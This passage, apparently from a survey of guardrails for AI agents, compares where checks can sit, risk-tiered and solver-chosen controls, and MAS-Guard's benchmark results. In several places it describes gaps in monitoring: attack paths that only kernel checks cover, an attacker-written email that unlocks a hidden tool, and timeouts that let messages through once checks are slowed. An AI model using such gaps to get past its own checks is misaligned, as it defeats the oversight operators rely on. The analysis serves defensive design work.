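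*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) examines which of 15 kinds of path a check can cover from different positions. A basic gateway in front of the tool servers can read the full content of each request, but reliably covers only one kind of path. The harness's own permission rules also have the tool's name and the session, and cover five. A check in the operating system's kernel could cover 13, but it can read only details such as file names and network addresses, not which tool or task they belong to. Five kinds of path bypass every position except the kernel, so combining the other positions still leaves those five uncovered.

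Existing products may check fewer actions than their position in the system allows. The kernel product that Toyoda and colleagues tested checked 7 of 15 test actions and missed all seven tool calls, because it did not monitor the relevant system events. Their test actions covered only four of the 15 kinds of path, so most of the comparison comes from analysis rather than measurement.

Yang's rules and judges read a description of the proposed action. A kernel check doesn't have that description by itself, so the 0.36 percent rate wouldn't carry over to it. AgentBouncer reduces this problem by also giving its arbiter the user's task and the current tool call. An operator could instead combine the kernel check with one in the harness, which can check tools that the kernel check misses because they work entirely within the harness's memory.

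A shared gate is also impossible if another company runs the subagent on its own computers, because the office can check only what it sends to the subagent and what it receives back.

### Where lighter protection makes sense

Uniform protection is wasteful when checks take a lot of time or compute and many actions can do little harm. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) argues that checking every tool call would add substantial overhead and delay, so its guardrail checks the agent's work once, just before the final reply. That timing works for harm in the reply itself, but it would be a poor choice for the office's outgoing messages, because the client list might already have been sent.

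It makes more sense to vary the checks according to an action's possible consequences. *AIRGuard* (2026) allows or just records low-risk actions, asks the user about ambiguous ones or inspects them further, and isolates or blocks high-risk ones. It does not permit an action that the task or policy does not allow, even if it estimates the risk as low, so a mistaken estimate does less damage.

*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) applies a similar idea to 100 tools for email, calendars and files. The agent cannot see a high-risk tool until an earlier step has established a particular fact. For example, the tool for sending email stays hidden until a step confirms the recipient. However, reading an email can count as that confirmation, so an attacker who wrote the email may be able to unlock the tool.

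If the assistant takes 500 actions a day and only five of them are irreversible, the owner can review those five carefully. Reviewing all 500 would take a hundred times as much attention and probably make each review worse.

Reversible actions need less protection because the loss is smaller. Under plan A, an attacker can already cause an expected loss of $1,000 through a script. A path whose worst outcome costs less than that, such as restoring a calendar from a backup, could go unchecked and still not be the attacker's best choice. But the owner has to judge the whole path, since most attacks that got past AgentBouncer consisted of steps that looked harmless individually.

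A rarely used path still needs protection, but rare use is a good reason to protect it differently. Few accidents will happen on a path that the office uses twice a month, but an attacker can use it at any time. Closing the path or having its owner approve each use would interrupt very little legitimate work.

### Computing the best set of controls

Larger systems have too many combinations to compare by hand, so Malacaria and Zhang use a solver. The operator maps the steps an attacker could take, lists the controls that work on each step, and enters each control's cost and the share of attacks that gets past it. Taking logarithms turns finding the attacker's best path into finding the shortest route through a network. The solver then replaces that problem with an equivalent one, called its dual, and combines it with the defender's choice of controls in a single calculation.

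Malacaria and Zhang compared the solver with two simpler methods on seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and the abuse of cloud accounts. One method selected the most effective controls without using the map. The other selected the controls that applied to the most steps, however weak they were. Both gave less consistent protection than the solver, so neither strong checks nor wide coverage is enough on its own.

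The map also matters when evaluating a plan. When four language models had the map, they gave the solver's plans the highest average score. When Malacaria and Zhang removed the map and the controls' names, the models preferred the method that just bought the most effective controls.

The solver depends on estimates that Malacaria and Zhang made by converting ratings of effectiveness and confidence into numbers, from 0.1 for the best controls to 0.9 for the worst. They cite earlier work in which using ranges instead of single numbers gave similar rankings, but this doesn't help if an estimate is badly wrong.

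In the office, one such estimate is the miss rate of GPT-5.5. Suppose plan B used GPT-5.5 alone on both the report and script paths. If the owner catches every harmful action that GPT-5.5 refers for review, the miss rate is 1.4 percent, and plan B is almost as good as plan A against an attacker who chooses the path. If the owner approves all of those actions, the miss rate is 9.8 percent, and plan A is about eight times better.

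Even if the owner is a perfect reviewer, putting the rules and GPT-5.5 on every path would be a better use of eight checks than plan B, reducing the miss rate to 0.36 percent everywhere. If the owner approves everything, the same pair would miss 1.8 percent, and the rules and Opus would be the better choice.

An equal division can also give the best guarantee without working best in practice. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) divides an allowed error rate among the steps of an agent's work. Under its stronger assumptions, equal shares give the highest guaranteed chance that no step fails. With four steps and a total of 10 percent, equal shares guarantee a 90.4 percent chance, while shares of 7, 1, 1 and 1 percent guarantee 90.2 percent. The uneven division could still work better if one step is much harder than the others.

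### Common checks at many boundaries

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that applies a common set of checks wherever users, tools and agents exchange information. Local checks look for malicious instructions in user messages and tool results, and for tool calls that the user didn't intend. Checks on the wider system enforce permitted routes, message formats and capabilities, and use a model to judge whether each message fits the agent's role.

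On six benchmarks, attack success fell from 27.1 to 4.8 percent with GPT-5.6-Terra as the agent, from 30.6 to 4.2 percent with Muse-Glimmer-30B, and from 30.9 to 8.8 percent with Grok-4.3. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by only 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

The average for GPT-5.6-Terra makes MAS-Guard look somewhat better than it is. About 35 percent of the attacks came from OverThink, a benchmark of planted puzzles that make an agent waste computation, and MAS-Guard stopped all of them. For the other attacks, the success rate fell from 23.0 to 7.5 percent.

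The next table gives attack success with GPT-5.6-Terra when Kachuee and colleagues turned on only some of the checks. ASB mainly tests attacks on one agent's tools and memory, ACIArena tests instructions that spread between agents, and AgentLeak tests leaks of private data.

| Checks | ASB | OverThink | ACIArena | AgentLeak | All six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.6% | 34.5% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 27.1% |
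| Local checks | 15.0% | 0.0% | 23.8% | 10.2% | 7.8% |
| Role and content checks | 36.6% | 34.6% | 12.0% | 5.7% | 21.7% |
| Both | 14.2% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 4.4% | 5.1% |
| All of MAS-Guard | 13.2% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 5.0% | 4.8% |

On each benchmark, using both kinds of check worked little or no better than using only the more effective kind. Using both did well overall because each kind covered attacks that the other mostly missed. This supports plan A's emphasis on leaving no path poorly guarded, but it is not a fixed-budget test, because Kachuee and colleagues did not try concentrating the same number of checks at one boundary.

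An attacker who could choose the type of attack would also do better than the averages suggest. With all the checks on, the highest attack success rate on any benchmark was 13.2 percent for GPT-5.6-Terra and 26.6 percent for Grok-4.3. FIDES, a more specialized defense that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work, had a higher worst case. With GPT-5.6-Terra, it cut attack success to 1.2 percent on ACIArena and to zero on AgentLeak, but left it at 39.3 percent on ASB.

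The results depend on good policies. Kachuee and colleagues had a language model write the policies from each benchmark's documentation and sample tasks. On AgentLeak, the policy listed exactly which data each task could use, and few offices could specify every task so precisely. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so nobody tried to exploit the system's exceptions.

One exception is that tool calls marked as read-only skip the check for unintended actions, which saves time but relies on the developer to mark each tool correctly. MAS-Guard also lets a message through if the system-level checks take longer than a set limit, 45 seconds in most of these tests. An attacker who could slow those checks down could bypass them all at once.
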